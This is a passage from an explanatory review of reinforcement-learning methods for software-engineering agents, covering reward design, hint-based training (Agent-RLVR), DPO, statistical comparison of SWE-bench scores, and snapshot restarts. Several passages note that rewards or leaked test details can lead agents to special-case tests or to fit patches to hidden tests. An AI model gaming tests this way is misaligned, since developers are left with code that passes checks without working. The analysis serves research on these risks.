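Golubev and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Much of its trouble came from misformatted commands. For instance, it would put two commands in one turn, and the scaffold would reject both. The team first used rejection fine-tuning: sampling many attempts, keeping the successful ones and training the model to imitate them. Ten attempts at each of 7,249 tasks produced 6,548 successes. The team left out the turns with format errors and trained for one pass over the rest, which raised the score to 20.5%.

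RL with DAPO followed in two stages. The first allowed 40 turns and 65,000 tokens of context, and the model reached 35.7%. The second doubled both limits and used 2,028 harder tasks, and the model reached 39.0%. The final model solved more tasks in one attempt than the original model solved in ten (31.0%), so training did more than make existing successes more frequent.

The evidence that the second stage helped is less convincing than the evidence for the first. Golubev and colleagues tested the models on tasks from May and June 2025 that were not in the training set. After the second stage, the score went from 36.5% to 35.0% on the May tasks and from 31.2% to 31.7% on the June tasks, both within the margin of error. On SWE-bench Verified, the final model scored 3.3 points higher than the first-stage model, but it also had twice as much context, which may account for some of the gain.

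The severe length penalty in this run began at 10 turns and grew to a full point at the turn limit, so in the first stage a pass after 25 turns earned 0.5 and a pass after 40 earned nothing. As published, the formula also gives different rewards to failures of different lengths, so a group of ten failures can still produce an update, which reinforces failing quickly.

Together AI and its partners at Agentica trained DeepSWE-Preview from Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning it first. They used about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, with 64 tasks and eight attempts per task at each step. The run took six days on 64 H100 processors, or about 9,200 processor-hours. The model's score rose from 23% to 42% over 200 steps, or about 100,000 attempts. To save time, they based the reward on a selected sample of each task's tests and set a limit of five minutes, compared with 30 in the official evaluation. A patch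 could therefore earn the reward and still fail a test outside the sample.

Song and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 6.2% of the benchmark. Fine-tuning on successful attempts by two stronger models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, raised that to 57.8%. RL with 32 tasks and four attempts each then added 3.6 points, or 18 of the 500 tasks. A smaller 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.8 points from RL. When a separate model picked the best of eight attempts, the larger model scored 70.2% before RL and 70.8% after. This suggests that RL mainly made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes solve.

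Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Yang and colleagues trained it on test results after it had gone through fine-tuning on stronger models' attempts and several other RL stages. It scored 50.8% before this training, and the finished model scored 50.2%. The difference is too small to mean anything, and the published scores give no evidence that training with groups of 64 improved performance on this benchmark.

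| Run | Training before RL on test results | Tasks × attempts per step | SWE-bench Verified before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | The model's own successes | 300 × 10, later 100 × 10 | 20.5% → 39.0% |
| DeepSWE-Preview, Together AI | None | 64 × 8 | 23% → 42.2% |
| SWE-Master, Song and colleagues | Successes of stronger models | 32 × 4 | 57.8% → 61.4% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues | Attempts by stronger models, other RL stages | 16 × 64 | 50.8% → 50.2% |

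The 2025 scores are now out of date. In July 2025, Together AI presented DeepSWE-Preview as the best open-weight coding agent, based on a score of 59% when it could choose among 16 attempts. By early 2026, a comparison by Song and colleagues listed the open models GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 at about 74%. The 2025 runs are still useful as evidence about method, but they differ in too many ways for the table to show which design is best.

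### Attempts that run out of turns

The runs differ in how they treat attempts in which the agent never submits. Together AI left these attempts out of the update to avoid rewarding accidental passes and the aimless editing that follows them. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, leaving them out prevented or delayed training collapse.

Golubev and colleagues advise caution about ignoring the longest attempts in training. In their run, these were often attempts in which the agent repeated the same actions in a loop. If training ignores them, the agent never gets a negative advantage for looping and may loop more.

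Early in Song and colleagues' RL run, about 20% of attempts hit a limit, and giving all of these a reward of zero made the average reward decline. When the team tested the unfinished patches, 24.3% resolved the issue, so roughly one attempt in twenty was a correct solution that received a reward of zero. In these cases, the agent had often hit the limit because it kept checking its work or had written tests that were too strict. When the team instead ignored the attempts that hit a limit, as Together AI had done, the reward also fell steadily and training collapsed.

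The solution was forced submission. When an attempt hits a limit, the system runs the tests on the code as it stands, and a pass earns 0.5 instead of 1. If a container fails to start, the attempt does not count, because the agent did not cause the failure.

The effect of the 0.5 depends on the rest of the group, because Song and colleagues compare each attempt with the mean of the others. If one attempt passes normally, one passes after a forced stop and two fail, the forced pass has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.33 = +0.17, and training reinforces it slightly. If two other attempts pass normally and one fails, the forced pass has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.67 = −0.17, and training discourages it slightly. The agent therefore gets some credit for solving a hard task late, but learns to finish easier tasks sooner.

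With this rule, the reward rose steadily when training started from the same fine-tuned model. Song and colleagues think Together AI's approach failed for them because their agent had already learned to work through long attempts on harder tasks, whereas DeepSWE-Preview started without fine-tuning and trained on easier tasks. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Forced submission still looks like the better default because it keeps the loops as negative examples and recovers the correct patches.

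### Making hard tasks informative without guidance

Fine-tuning before RL has the largest effect of the available remedies because it raises the success rate itself. At the 6.2% success rate that Song and colleagues' model started with, 77% of groups of four attempts would provide no training signal, compared with 14% at a success rate of 57.8%. Both figures are too low because real tasks vary in difficulty, but the improvement is still large, which explains how a run with only four attempts per task could work.

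Fine-tuning a model on its own successes does not require a stronger model, but it can only use tasks the model sometimes solves. Imitating a stronger model removes that limit but can leave less for RL to add. Together AI tried RL on four models fine-tuned on attempts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, and none had improved after 100 rounds. Song and colleagues did get a gain from RL after imitation.

Dropping tasks that the agent always or never solves saves computation if the developer does it before training. DAPO's filter discards uninformative attempts only after the system has run them. Yang and colleagues instead made 16 attempts at each task before training, then removed the tasks where every attempt passed and a random 90% of those where none did.

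Keeping a tenth of the unsolved tasks makes sense because 16 failures don't prove that the model can't solve a task. A task with a 5% success rate fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, yet a group of 64 attempts would almost certainly include at least one success to learn from. The Qwen team found that many unsolved tasks are badly made, so removing most of them also cleans the data.

Some task collections may work better for RL than others because fewer of their tasks go unsolved. In Song and colleagues' data, the two stronger models made 3 to 12 attempts at each task and never solved 56% of the tasks from SWE-Gym, 55% from SWE-smith and 29% from R2E-Gym. This fits Together AI's experience of making good progress on R2E-Gym and little on the other two.

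There is less direct evidence that dropping tasks helps. When fine-tuning on successful attempts, Song and colleagues report 57.8% with a filter that removes always-solved and never-solved tasks, and 54.2% without it. Tasks that no attempt solves add nothing to this data with or without the filter, so the gain must come from removing tasks that every attempt solves. That gain may not carry over to RL, where easy tasks mostly waste computation.

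Ordering tasks by difficulty relies on success rates changing during training. If the agent solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts is nearly useless for training, but if practice on easier tasks raises the rate to 20%, five groups in six become informative. Golubev and colleagues did something similar before the second stage of training, when they removed the tasks that the agent had never solved and those it had solved at least two thirds of the time. They also changed the turn limit, context length, batch size and update limits at that point, so their result is weak evidence about ordering. Together AI credits R2E-Gym with a natural progression from easier to harder tasks, but did not compare different orders.

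These methods work best on tasks that the agent already solves occasionally. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 64 attempts contains no successes 94% of the time, and there may be no easier task that teaches the missing step. Training on test results alone can also make an agent worse. In a later experiment on restarts, a plain GRPO baseline scored lower than its starting model on two benchmarks.

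## Giving hints after a failed attempt

When an agent almost never solves a task, a hint may help it succeed within a few attempts, when it might otherwise have needed hundreds. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, presents a training method based on this idea. Siegel and Hendryx, also writing for Scale AI, compare the agent to a student and the hint writer to a teacher. Training changes only the student.

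### One round of Agent-RLVR

The training set had 817 tasks from 27 Python repositories, and most of the tasks came from SWE-Gym. One round of training goes like this:

1. The agent attempts each task without help, and the system runs the tests on its patch.
2. If the patch fails or the agent produces no patch, a stronger model writes a hint. Da and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
3. The agent starts the task again from the beginning, with the hint added to its instructions.
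4. The system runs the same tests on the new patch.
5. Each passing attempt, with or without a hint, forms a pair with a failed attempt at the same task made without a hint.
6. The model trains in two stages. It first imitates a fifth of the passing attempts, all of them made without hints. It then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO).

Da and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per task and ended up with 8,186 attempts for training, half of them passing. They ran only one such round.

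The agent was also simpler than the one in the date parser example. Its scaffold, a cut-down version of a program called Agentless, had two fixed steps: the model located the code that needed to change, then wrote the repair.

### What a hint contains

Da and colleagues gave Claude the issue, the reference patch and the error trace from the failed attempt, and asked it for a hint containing a plan, feedback on the error, and the location in the code. They call the location "environment interaction", but it is only a file path, usually with a function name or line number.

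Suppose an attempt at the date parser handled `+02:00` and crashed on `Z`. A hint in this format might read:

> Plan: Parse the UTC offset that follows the time, and attach it to the returned date. The offset can be a sign with hours and minutes, or the letter `Z`.
>
> Feedback on the error: The last attempt crashed on `"2024-03-10T09:00:00Z"` because it tried to split `Z` into hours and minutes.
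>
> Location: `parser.py`, in `parse_date`, at the line that extracts the offset.

The three parts help with different failures. An agent that never found the right line mainly needs the location, which nearly completes the first step in a locate-and-repair scaffold. The feedback is more useful to an agent that came close. Da and colleagues hoped the plan would lead the agent to approaches it would not otherwise try.

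The instructions for the second attempt tell the agent to assume that no work has been done yet and to explain its reasoning as if it had no hint. The training pair then contains the issue without the hint, because the agent will have no hint in real use.

### Learning from one pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO for cases where people have judged which of two answers is better. In Agent-RLVR the tests make this judgment. For one pair, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

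L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

Here x is the task, y⁺ is the passing attempt and y⁻ is the failing one. The probability of an attempt is π under the model in training and π_ref under a frozen copy from just before DPO. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how much a change in probability counts.

Let y⁺ be a hinted attempt at the date parser that handles both strings, and y⁻ the attempt that crashed on `Z`. When DPO starts, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the passing attempt and halves that of the failing one, the logarithms become +0.69 and −0.69, and their difference is 1.39. If β is 0.5, σ(0.69) is 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41.

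Each pair also influences training less as the model learns to rank it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's update is multiplied by a weight equal to one minus the σ value. In the example, this weight falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If the passing attempt became half as probable and the failing one an eighth as probable, the loss would also be 0.41. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that correct fixes are becoming more common.

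DPO can use attempts collected earlier, so the containers don't have to run as fast as training. But every pair needs a passing attempt, so if all eight attempts at a task fail, DPO can't learn from them, and neither can GRPO. A hint can help the model produce a passing attempt.

### Results

Da and colleagues report these scores for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on SWE-bench Verified. All models worked without hints during the test.

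| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuning on passing attempts, including hinted ones | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuning on passing attempts made without hints | 20.8% |
| Agent-RLVR without the hinted attempts | 19.8% |
| Agent-RLVR | 22.4% |
| Agent-RLVR, with a reward model choosing among 32 patches | 27.8% |

Two smaller models improved by similar amounts. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 6.8% to 18.0%, and a 32-billion-parameter model went from 8.8% to 21.6%.

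The full method scored 13 points higher than the original model. When Da and colleagues left out the hinted attempts, the gain was still 10.4 points, slightly less than plain fine-tuning without hints achieved. On this measure, the evidence for hints is therefore the 2.6-point difference between the two versions of the method.

Training the model to simply imitate hinted attempts seemed to hurt its performance. Da and colleagues think the model came to rely too much on the hint in its instructions, which was missing during the test.

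The reward model in the last row is a separate model that scores finished patches, and it played no part in the agent's reward. At least one of the 32 patches was correct for 38.4% of tasks, so the reward model achieved about a third of the possible improvement over a single attempt. Its training data included hinted attempts, but it was not compared with a reward model trained without them.

### Did the hints cause the gain?

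Da and colleagues call guidance critical to the method. But the 2.6-point difference is 13 of 500 tasks (112 against 99), and chance alone could produce it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for the standard error of a model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the n tasks that the model solves. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For a score of 22.4% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.9 points and the interval is about ±3.7 points.

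Da and colleagues label the ±3.6 beside this score a standard deviation. However, all eight of their margins match the formula for a 95% confidence interval to within about 0.1 points, so they appear to be confidence intervals that reflect the limited number of tasks. They do not measure how much the score would vary across repeated training runs.

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For scores of 22.4% and 19.8%, this is 2.6 points, as large as the difference itself. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2.5 to +7.7 points. With this method, a test would need about 3,900 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.6 points.

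When both models attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing their results task by task, which is more sensitive. Tasks that both models solve or both fail cancel out, so only the disagreements add uncertainty. A lead of 13 tasks would be statistically clear if the models disagreed on at most 43 tasks, for example if the hint-trained model alone solved 28 and the other alone solved 15. Da and colleagues report only the totals, so readers can't check how often the models disagreed.

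Repeated tests of a single model also give different scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Always choosing the most probable token, as Da and colleagues did for their single-attempt scores, did not remove the variation. The agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested worked over many turns, so their scores probably varied more than those of a two-step scaffold would. Retraining the model would add variation that neither study measured.

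Even if the difference is real, hints are not the only possible cause:

- Leaving out the hinted attempts also left fewer pairs for DPO, so the comparison changed the amount of data as well as its source.
- A failed task got a second attempt, which might have passed without a hint. Da and colleagues report no comparison in which the agent simply tried again.
- Some of the attempts in the training data came from Claude itself. The model could therefore learn by imitating Claude's solutions as well as from its own hinted successes.

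The paper does not report how Claude's attempts were distributed across the training data. If they were equally common in both versions, they would help explain the rise from 9.4% but not the last 2.6 points. If most were in the hinted part, they could also explain some of the last 2.6 points. Pairing a passing attempt by Claude with a failing one by Qwen also carries a risk for DPO, because the model can reduce the loss by copying Claude's style without learning the fix.

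The experiment also provides little evidence about longer training or more independent agents. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a gain from one training cycle does not show that further cycles would keep improving the model. A two-step scaffold avoids most of the credit assignment problem that arises over a hundred turns.

### Evidence in favour of hints

The lead of the model trained with hinted data grew from 2.6 percentage points to 4.2 when each model had more attempts. With 32 attempts per task, that model solved 38.4% of tasks at least once, compared with 34.2% for the other model.

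This is to be expected if hints help with sparse rewards. Training on unaided successes mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already solve sometimes. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from Scale AI, reports this pattern across mathematics, science and coding, where most of the improvement came from problems that the untrained model could already solve within 16 tries. Hinted successes can add solutions that the model would not otherwise have found, and their effect should be clearest when the model has many tries.

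The 4.2-point lead, which amounts to 21 tasks, is also easier to distinguish from chance if the models are compared task by task. It would be statistically significant if no more than about 115 tasks were solved by only one of the models. For that, the stronger model must also have solved at least 124 of the 171 tasks that the weaker one solved, which seems likely because the two had the same starting point and much of the same training data. In relative terms, though, the lead did not grow, since it was 13% with one attempt and 12% with 32.

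*Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) adds some support from mathematics problems with images. Hints had little effect in the project's earlier rounds, when the share of groups with no correct answer fell from about 77% to 30% during training. They helped on a set of problems where successes were rarer. Models trained with hints reached about 52% on that set, while their teacher scored 27.9% on the pool of problems, so the models were doing more than copying the teacher.

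Agent-RLVR also based every reward on test results, so a misleading hint could waste an attempt but could not make a failing patch count as passing.

### A hint compared with a fresh attempt

A hint is worth using only if it works better than spending the same computation on another ordinary attempt. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) puts this into a formula. Suppose an ordinary attempt succeeds with probability p and a hinted one with probability s. After K ordinary attempts and K_g hinted ones, the chance of at least one success is

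1 − (1 − p)^K × (1 − s)^K_g.

If the success rate p of an ordinary attempt is 1%, at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds 15% of the time. If eight of the sixteen include a hint that raises their success rate s to 4%, the chance of at least one success rises to 33%. If the hint distracts the agent and s is below p, sixteen ordinary attempts would work better.

The Agent-RLVR data do not quite settle whether its hints pass this test. Without hints, the agent solved an average of 138 tasks, or 16.9%, and with hints it solved 165, or 20.3%. If the agent had a hint for every task when it solved the 165, then the hints helped. But the 165 may instead include 138 unaided successes and 27 tasks solved on a second try. In that case, the agent solved only 4% of the 679 failed tasks after a hint, and it might have solved some of those on a second try anyway.

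Under either reading, the improvement is small given that the hint names the right file and comes from a model that has seen the answer. The agent may have been too weak to write the repair even when it knew where to make it. Faulty tasks could also have limited the improvement, since most of the training set came from SWE-Gym, where Song and colleagues' stronger models failed to solve more than half of the tasks.

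*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of help. After a failure, the system restores the repository and gives the agent its failed patch and an excerpt of the test output. It uses no teacher and does not reveal the reference patch. The paper also makes the missing comparison, testing this help against a second attempt that starts from the issue alone, with three versions of Qwen3.5-4B.

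| Model | Failures solved on a second try with feedback | Failures solved on a fresh second try |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| After ordinary GRPO | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| After training on second attempts with feedback | 19.0% | 17.0% |

Feedback helped only the model that had been trained with it. The other two did better when they started over, perhaps because seeing the failed patch led them to repeat the same mistake. Even the model trained with feedback scored 15.7% when shown the failed patch without the test output, which was lower than with a fresh attempt.

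The differences in the table are small, about 1.1 to 1.7 standard errors each by Miller's unpaired formula, so none is conclusive by itself. Still, the results don't support the assumption that an untrained model benefits from more information about its failure. A written hint may work better than raw test output because the writer can interpret the error and has seen the correct fix.

Liufu and colleagues also tested the effect of extra attempts during training. Ordinary GRPO reached 38.9% on the first attempt, GRPO with fresh second attempts reached 40.4%, and the full method reached 41.7%, so about half of the full method's gain over ordinary GRPO came without any feedback. A replication of Agent-RLVR should likewise compare a run with hinted second attempts to one with the same number of fresh attempts.

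### Choosing the hints

Later methods differ from Agent-RLVR mainly in who writes the hint, what the writer sees and when the agent gets help. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains the hint writer together with the model that solves the problems. This paper and the work of Nath and colleagues used hints for mathematics, where an attempt is a single written answer, so the results may not carry over to long coding tasks.

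| Method | Writer | What the writer sees | When the model gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Issue, reference patch, error trace | After a failed attempt |
| Nath and colleagues | GPT-4o | Problem and reference solution | When every attempt in the group fails |
| Xia and colleagues | A 4-billion-parameter model that is also in training | Problem, reference solution, one failed attempt | When every attempt in the group fails |
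| Liufu and colleagues | None: the system passes on the failed patch and test output | – | After a failed attempt |

Da and colleagues used a language model instead of human experts to write the hints because of cost. A strong model is a reasonable choice, but if the aim is to measure the effect of guidance, it should write only the hints and contribute no attempts. A model that is given the answer may not need to be very large. Xia and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to write hints for a 7-billion-parameter model.

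An agent that writes its own hints doesn't need a teacher, but it makes more mistakes. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) examined 75 hints that a model had written about its own attempts at customer service tasks. About a third were wrong or empty, though this figure is approximate because one person did all the labelling. That method can tolerate a bad hint because the hint affects the training signal for only one turn, whereas in Agent-RLVR a bad hint can mislead the agent for the whole second attempt.

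**What the writer may see.** The reference patch helps the hint writer identify the real cause of the failure, but it also makes it easy to give the answer away. Test output can lead the writer to include expected values in the hint, which makes it easier for the agent to special-case the tests. *SPROUT* (2026) reports that agents often repeat hints based on test results and quote test names or expected values from them.

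The helper in *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) works under tighter limits. It can steer a coding agent towards a given piece of evidence, such as a few lines in a particular file, by rewriting one step of the agent's attempt. It can't see the reference patch or the tests, and its reasoning must follow from what the agent has already seen. For hints about a whole attempt, a sensible compromise is to show the hint writer the reference patch and a short description of the error, but not the test code. The developer can then reject any hint that contains a name or value found only in the tests.

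Xia and colleagues use algebra to illustrate the problem of how much a hint should reveal. A hint to try factoring suggests a strategy that the model could have found by itself, while a hint that gives the factors does the main step for it. For the date parser, a hint that suggests a strategy might be "check which forms the offset can take", and one that does the main step might be "if the string ends in `Z`, set the offset to zero".

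To measure how much a success depended on the hint, the method compares the probability of the successful attempt with and without it. If the attempt is almost as probable without the hint, the model has a good chance of reproducing it later. A much lower probability means the success depended on the hint. The hint writer receives the highest reward when about half of the hinted attempts pass and those successes do not depend heavily on the hint. It is penalized for hints that reveal the final answer or a key intermediate calculation.

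The Agent-RLVR prompt is less strict. It requires specific, actionable advice and doesn't forbid revealing the fix. Its length limit is also unclear, since it allows 200 to 300 words for the plan and the feedback but then specifies one or two sentences for each. A developer could start with a general hint and add the location only if the agent keeps failing. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* similarly reduces help as the model becomes more likely to succeed alone.

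Da et al. give the agent a hint after each failed attempt, even on tasks where other attempts passed. The agent can already learn from those tasks because they have both successes and failures. Nath et al. and Xia et al. give hints only when every attempt in a group has failed, so the extra computation goes to tasks from which the agent would otherwise learn nothing.

The second approach can require far fewer hinted attempts. At a success rate of 16.9%, the first approach needs a second attempt after 83% of first attempts. If every task were equally hard, only 23% of groups of eight would fail completely. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes complete failures more common and reduces the difference between the approaches. Waiting for a whole group to fail also works better with online training, because the system can stop giving hints on a task as soon as the agent begins to solve it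 alone.

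## Restarting a failed attempt from an intermediate step

With the hint methods described so far, the second attempt starts again from the issue. The agent has to find the right file, install the packages and reproduce the bug again, even if it did all of this correctly the first time. A long attempt may fail because of one mistake after fifty correct turns. Restarting from turn fifty keeps the correct work, so the agent doesn't have to repeat it.

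A restart can also make success more likely. An agent might solve a task 2% of the time from the beginning, but 20% of the time once it has reproduced the bug and found the cause. With groups of eight attempts, starting from the later point would cut the share of uninformative groups, in which every attempt fails, from 85% to 17%.

### Restoring files, packages and conversation together

A snapshot is a saved copy of the state that an attempt has reached. Suppose an attempt at the date parser installs a time zone package at turn 3, edits `parser.py` at turn 4 and goes wrong at turn 6. To restart after turn 4, the system has to restore three things to that moment:

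- **The files.** Without the edit, the agent would build on code that it remembers writing but that isn't there.
- **The installed packages.** Without the time zone package, the program would crash for a reason that the history doesn't explain.
- **The conversation.** Without it, the agent would find a half-edited repository and have to work out what the edit was for.

SWE-agent and a similar scaffold, OpenHands, reset the repository with Git, which restores only the files it tracks. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that undoing file edits also leaves running programs in a state that no longer matches the files. Without a copy of the machine's memory, the system can recover their state only by replaying every earlier command.

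In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a task to compare restarting from a full snapshot with restarting from only the saved code changes. The task's tests need a database that the agent creates outside the repository. Four of the five attempts from a full snapshot passed. All five attempts from the saved code changes failed, as did all five from the beginning. On another task, where all the progress was in files, all four attempts from the code changes alone passed.

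*SPROUT*, a training method from October 2026, runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine. After every turn, it saves the state of the whole disk and the conversation so far. To save space, each snapshot stores only the parts of the disk that changed during that turn.

The method requires every command to finish before the turn ends and forbids background programs, so everything later turns need is on the disk and the method doesn't have to save the machine's memory. The drawback is that the agent can't keep a server running between turns, which some real tasks require.

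### Restarting without guidance

Graviet and Shah also compared restarts with fresh attempts. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 on five tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and ran each strategy five times per task with the same budget of a million tokens. One strategy used the budget for three fresh attempts. The other made one attempt, then up to two more from snapshots of it. Fresh attempts solved the task in 17 of the 25 runs and restarts in 6. The experiment is small, but Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots were used, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against snapshots.

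Graviet and Shah identify several causes. The restarted agent started with the saved machine but without the earlier conversation, so it had to rediscover how the repository worked. One such agent used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. Snapshots also preserved mistakes, and agents tended to keep editing around a wrong solution. The system chose snapshots by signs of activity, such as file edits and test runs, which are weak evidence that the work is on the right track.

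Keeping the conversation avoids the first problem. *SWE-Replay* (2026) resumes an earlier attempt at a chosen step and samples a new action to replace the old one. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points higher than fresh sampling, at lower cost. The gains are small, perhaps because an agent with the same history often makes the same choice again.

Other methods therefore add guidance at the restart point. *PAUSE* (2026) returns to the last recorded reasoning step before the agent's first edit to the source code, and a separate planner proposes a repair. Always restarting there is simple, but it discards every edit, including correct ones.

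### Adding one corrective turn

SPROUT chooses the restart point separately for each failure and uses the same model for every role:

1. The agent makes an ordinary attempt, and the system runs the tests.
2. If the attempt fails, the model receives a new prompt that asks it to analyse the failure. It reads the whole attempt and the test diagnostics, such as which tests failed, and suggests where to restart.
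3. Under another prompt, the model acts as a reviewer. It reads the analyses of all attempts so far, chooses the restart points and writes one corrective turn for each. The turn consists of brief reasoning and one or more commands.
4. The system restores the disk and the conversation, runs the commands and adds their real output to the conversation.
5. The agent continues without further help until it submits, and the tests decide the reward.

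Suppose that in one attempt at the date parser, the agent fixed the handling of `+02:00` at turn 4, tested that string at turn 5 and then submitted. The diagnostics show a crash on `Z`. The reviewer might restart after turn 5 and write, "The issue also lists a string that ends in `Z`. I'll run it before submitting." The next command produces the crash, and the agent has to fix it.

No stronger model takes part, so the improvement can't come from imitating one, as it could in Agent-RLVR.

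The researchers first tested this procedure without training, as a way to find successful attempts. After a failure, the system could restart up to four times in a first round and three times in a second, stopping after a round that produced a pass. The tasks came from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks. The benchmark is unrelated to the model DeepSWE-Preview.

| Model | One attempt | Best of four fresh attempts | One attempt plus restarts | Tokens used by restarts, relative to four fresh attempts |
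|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 32% |

The results in the restart column come from a search in which the reviewer saw diagnostics from the hidden tests, so they don't show how often these models can solve the tasks unaided. Someone with a new bug to fix would have no such tests. The comparison also favours restarts, because the fresh attempts received no diagnostics. A fairer test would give the same diagnostics to an agent that starts over.

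### What the corrective turn contributes

The researchers tested the procedure with GPT-5.6 Luna, removing one part at a time. The full procedure solved 85.8% of the tasks. The solve rate fell to 49.6% when the agent continued from the chosen snapshot without a corrective turn, and to 53.1% when the reviewer wrote the turn knowing only that the attempt had failed.

In a related experiment with this model, first attempts solved 52 of the 113 tasks. If these tests used the same first attempts, the full method solved 45 of the 61 remaining tasks, restarts without the corrective turn solved 4, and restarts without diagnostics solved 8.

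The weaker versions also restarted less often than the full method, 183 and 153 times compared with 325, so the scores exaggerate the contribution of each part. The difference is still large per restart, as 14% of the full method's restarts rescued a task, compared with 2% and 5% for the weaker versions.

The 183 restarts without a corrective turn come to about three per failed task. Four fresh attempts also give a failed task three more tries, but they solved 68.1% of the tasks, compared with 49.6% for restarts. Restarts take less computation, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result agrees with Graviet and Shah's and suggests that an agent returning to an earlier step needs some reason to act differently.

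New feedback was also more useful than extra tries. With eight restarts in a single round, the method solved 76.1% of the tasks. With eight rounds of one restart each, it solved 91.2% and used 29% fewer tokens, because each restart could respond to the previous failure. Even 32 restarts in a single round solved only 77.9%. However, multiple rounds have to run one after another. They also feed more information from the hidden tests into the search, which may lead the agent towards a patch that works for little beyond those tests.

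### Why the guidance takes the form of a turn

The reviewer could instead add a message to the conversation telling the agent what to fix. The researchers decided against this because agents tend to repeat such hints, so removing the hint from the training text would leave replies that refer to a missing message.

A corrective turn can stay in the training text because it has the same form as the agent's other turns and its commands produce real output. The agent then learns the corrective action itself. The reviewer's instructions forbid any mention of snapshots, other attempts or hidden tests, and the turn has to make sense as the next step after the history the agent can see.

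During training, the method separates the guidance from the diagnostics more strictly. The reviewer reduces the diagnostics to a short direction, such as "check the other offset formats". The model then writes the turn using only this direction and the visible history, and a judge rejects turns that break the rules.

This limits leaks but can't remove them. If the hidden tests included a negative offset, the direction might be to check negative offsets, which the agent might never have thought to do alone. The agent would then train on choices it made with help it won't have later.

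### How a training group works

Each training group has eight attempts, as in many GRPO runs, but only two start from the beginning. The other six are branches, three from each of those two.

The reviewer chooses a restart point in each of the two first attempts, and a branch continues from each point. The branches receive a corrective turn only if both first attempts failed. At a success rate of 20%, both fail 64% of the time, and this happens less often on easier tasks, so the agent receives guidance mainly on hard ones.

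The system starts four branches from each first attempt and keeps the first three to finish. This avoids waiting for slow branches, though it probably favours short ones. If a first attempt yields fewer than three completed branches, the system replaces the task.

When at least one first attempt passes, the advantages follow the usual GRPO formula. When both first attempts fail, a branch that passes gets an advantage of +1 and a branch that fails gets 0. The first attempts still get the usual advantage, which is negative if any branch passes. If all eight attempts fail, the group still provides no training signal.

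Suppose both first attempts at the date parser fail, and one branch from each then passes. Two of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Attempt | Ordinary GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Two failed first attempts | −0.58 each | −0.58 each |
| Two passing branches | +1.73 each | +1 each |
| Four failed branches | −0.58 each | 0 each |

The zero for failed branches means that training doesn't discourage the good work they inherited or the corrective turn itself.

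The method also controls how often the model trains on each inherited turn. For the first passing branch from a failed attempt, the model trains on the full history, including inherited turns. For later passing branches from the same attempt, it leaves out the shared turns. Otherwise, three passing branches would reinforce the same opening turns three times. When a first attempt has passed, the model trains only on the turns after the restart for all branches in the group.

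In the example, the inherited turns appear in both the failed first attempt and the passing branch. If the two attempts are equally long, the total push on these turns is 1 − 0.58 = +0.42. The mistake that followed gets −0.58, and the corrective turn gets +1.

The formula can penalize good opening turns when most of the branches pass. If four of the six branches pass, the first attempts get −1, which cancels the +1 for the inherited turns. If five pass, the first attempts get −1.29, so training makes the good opening turns less likely. Such groups may be rare, but a corrective turn that reveals too much could produce them.

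### Results of training with restarts

The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B on the 2,115 tasks with the longest reference patches in a filtered version of SWE-rebench V2. Plain GRPO used the same tasks and settings, with eight fresh attempts per group. Each update covered 32 tasks, or 256 attempts.

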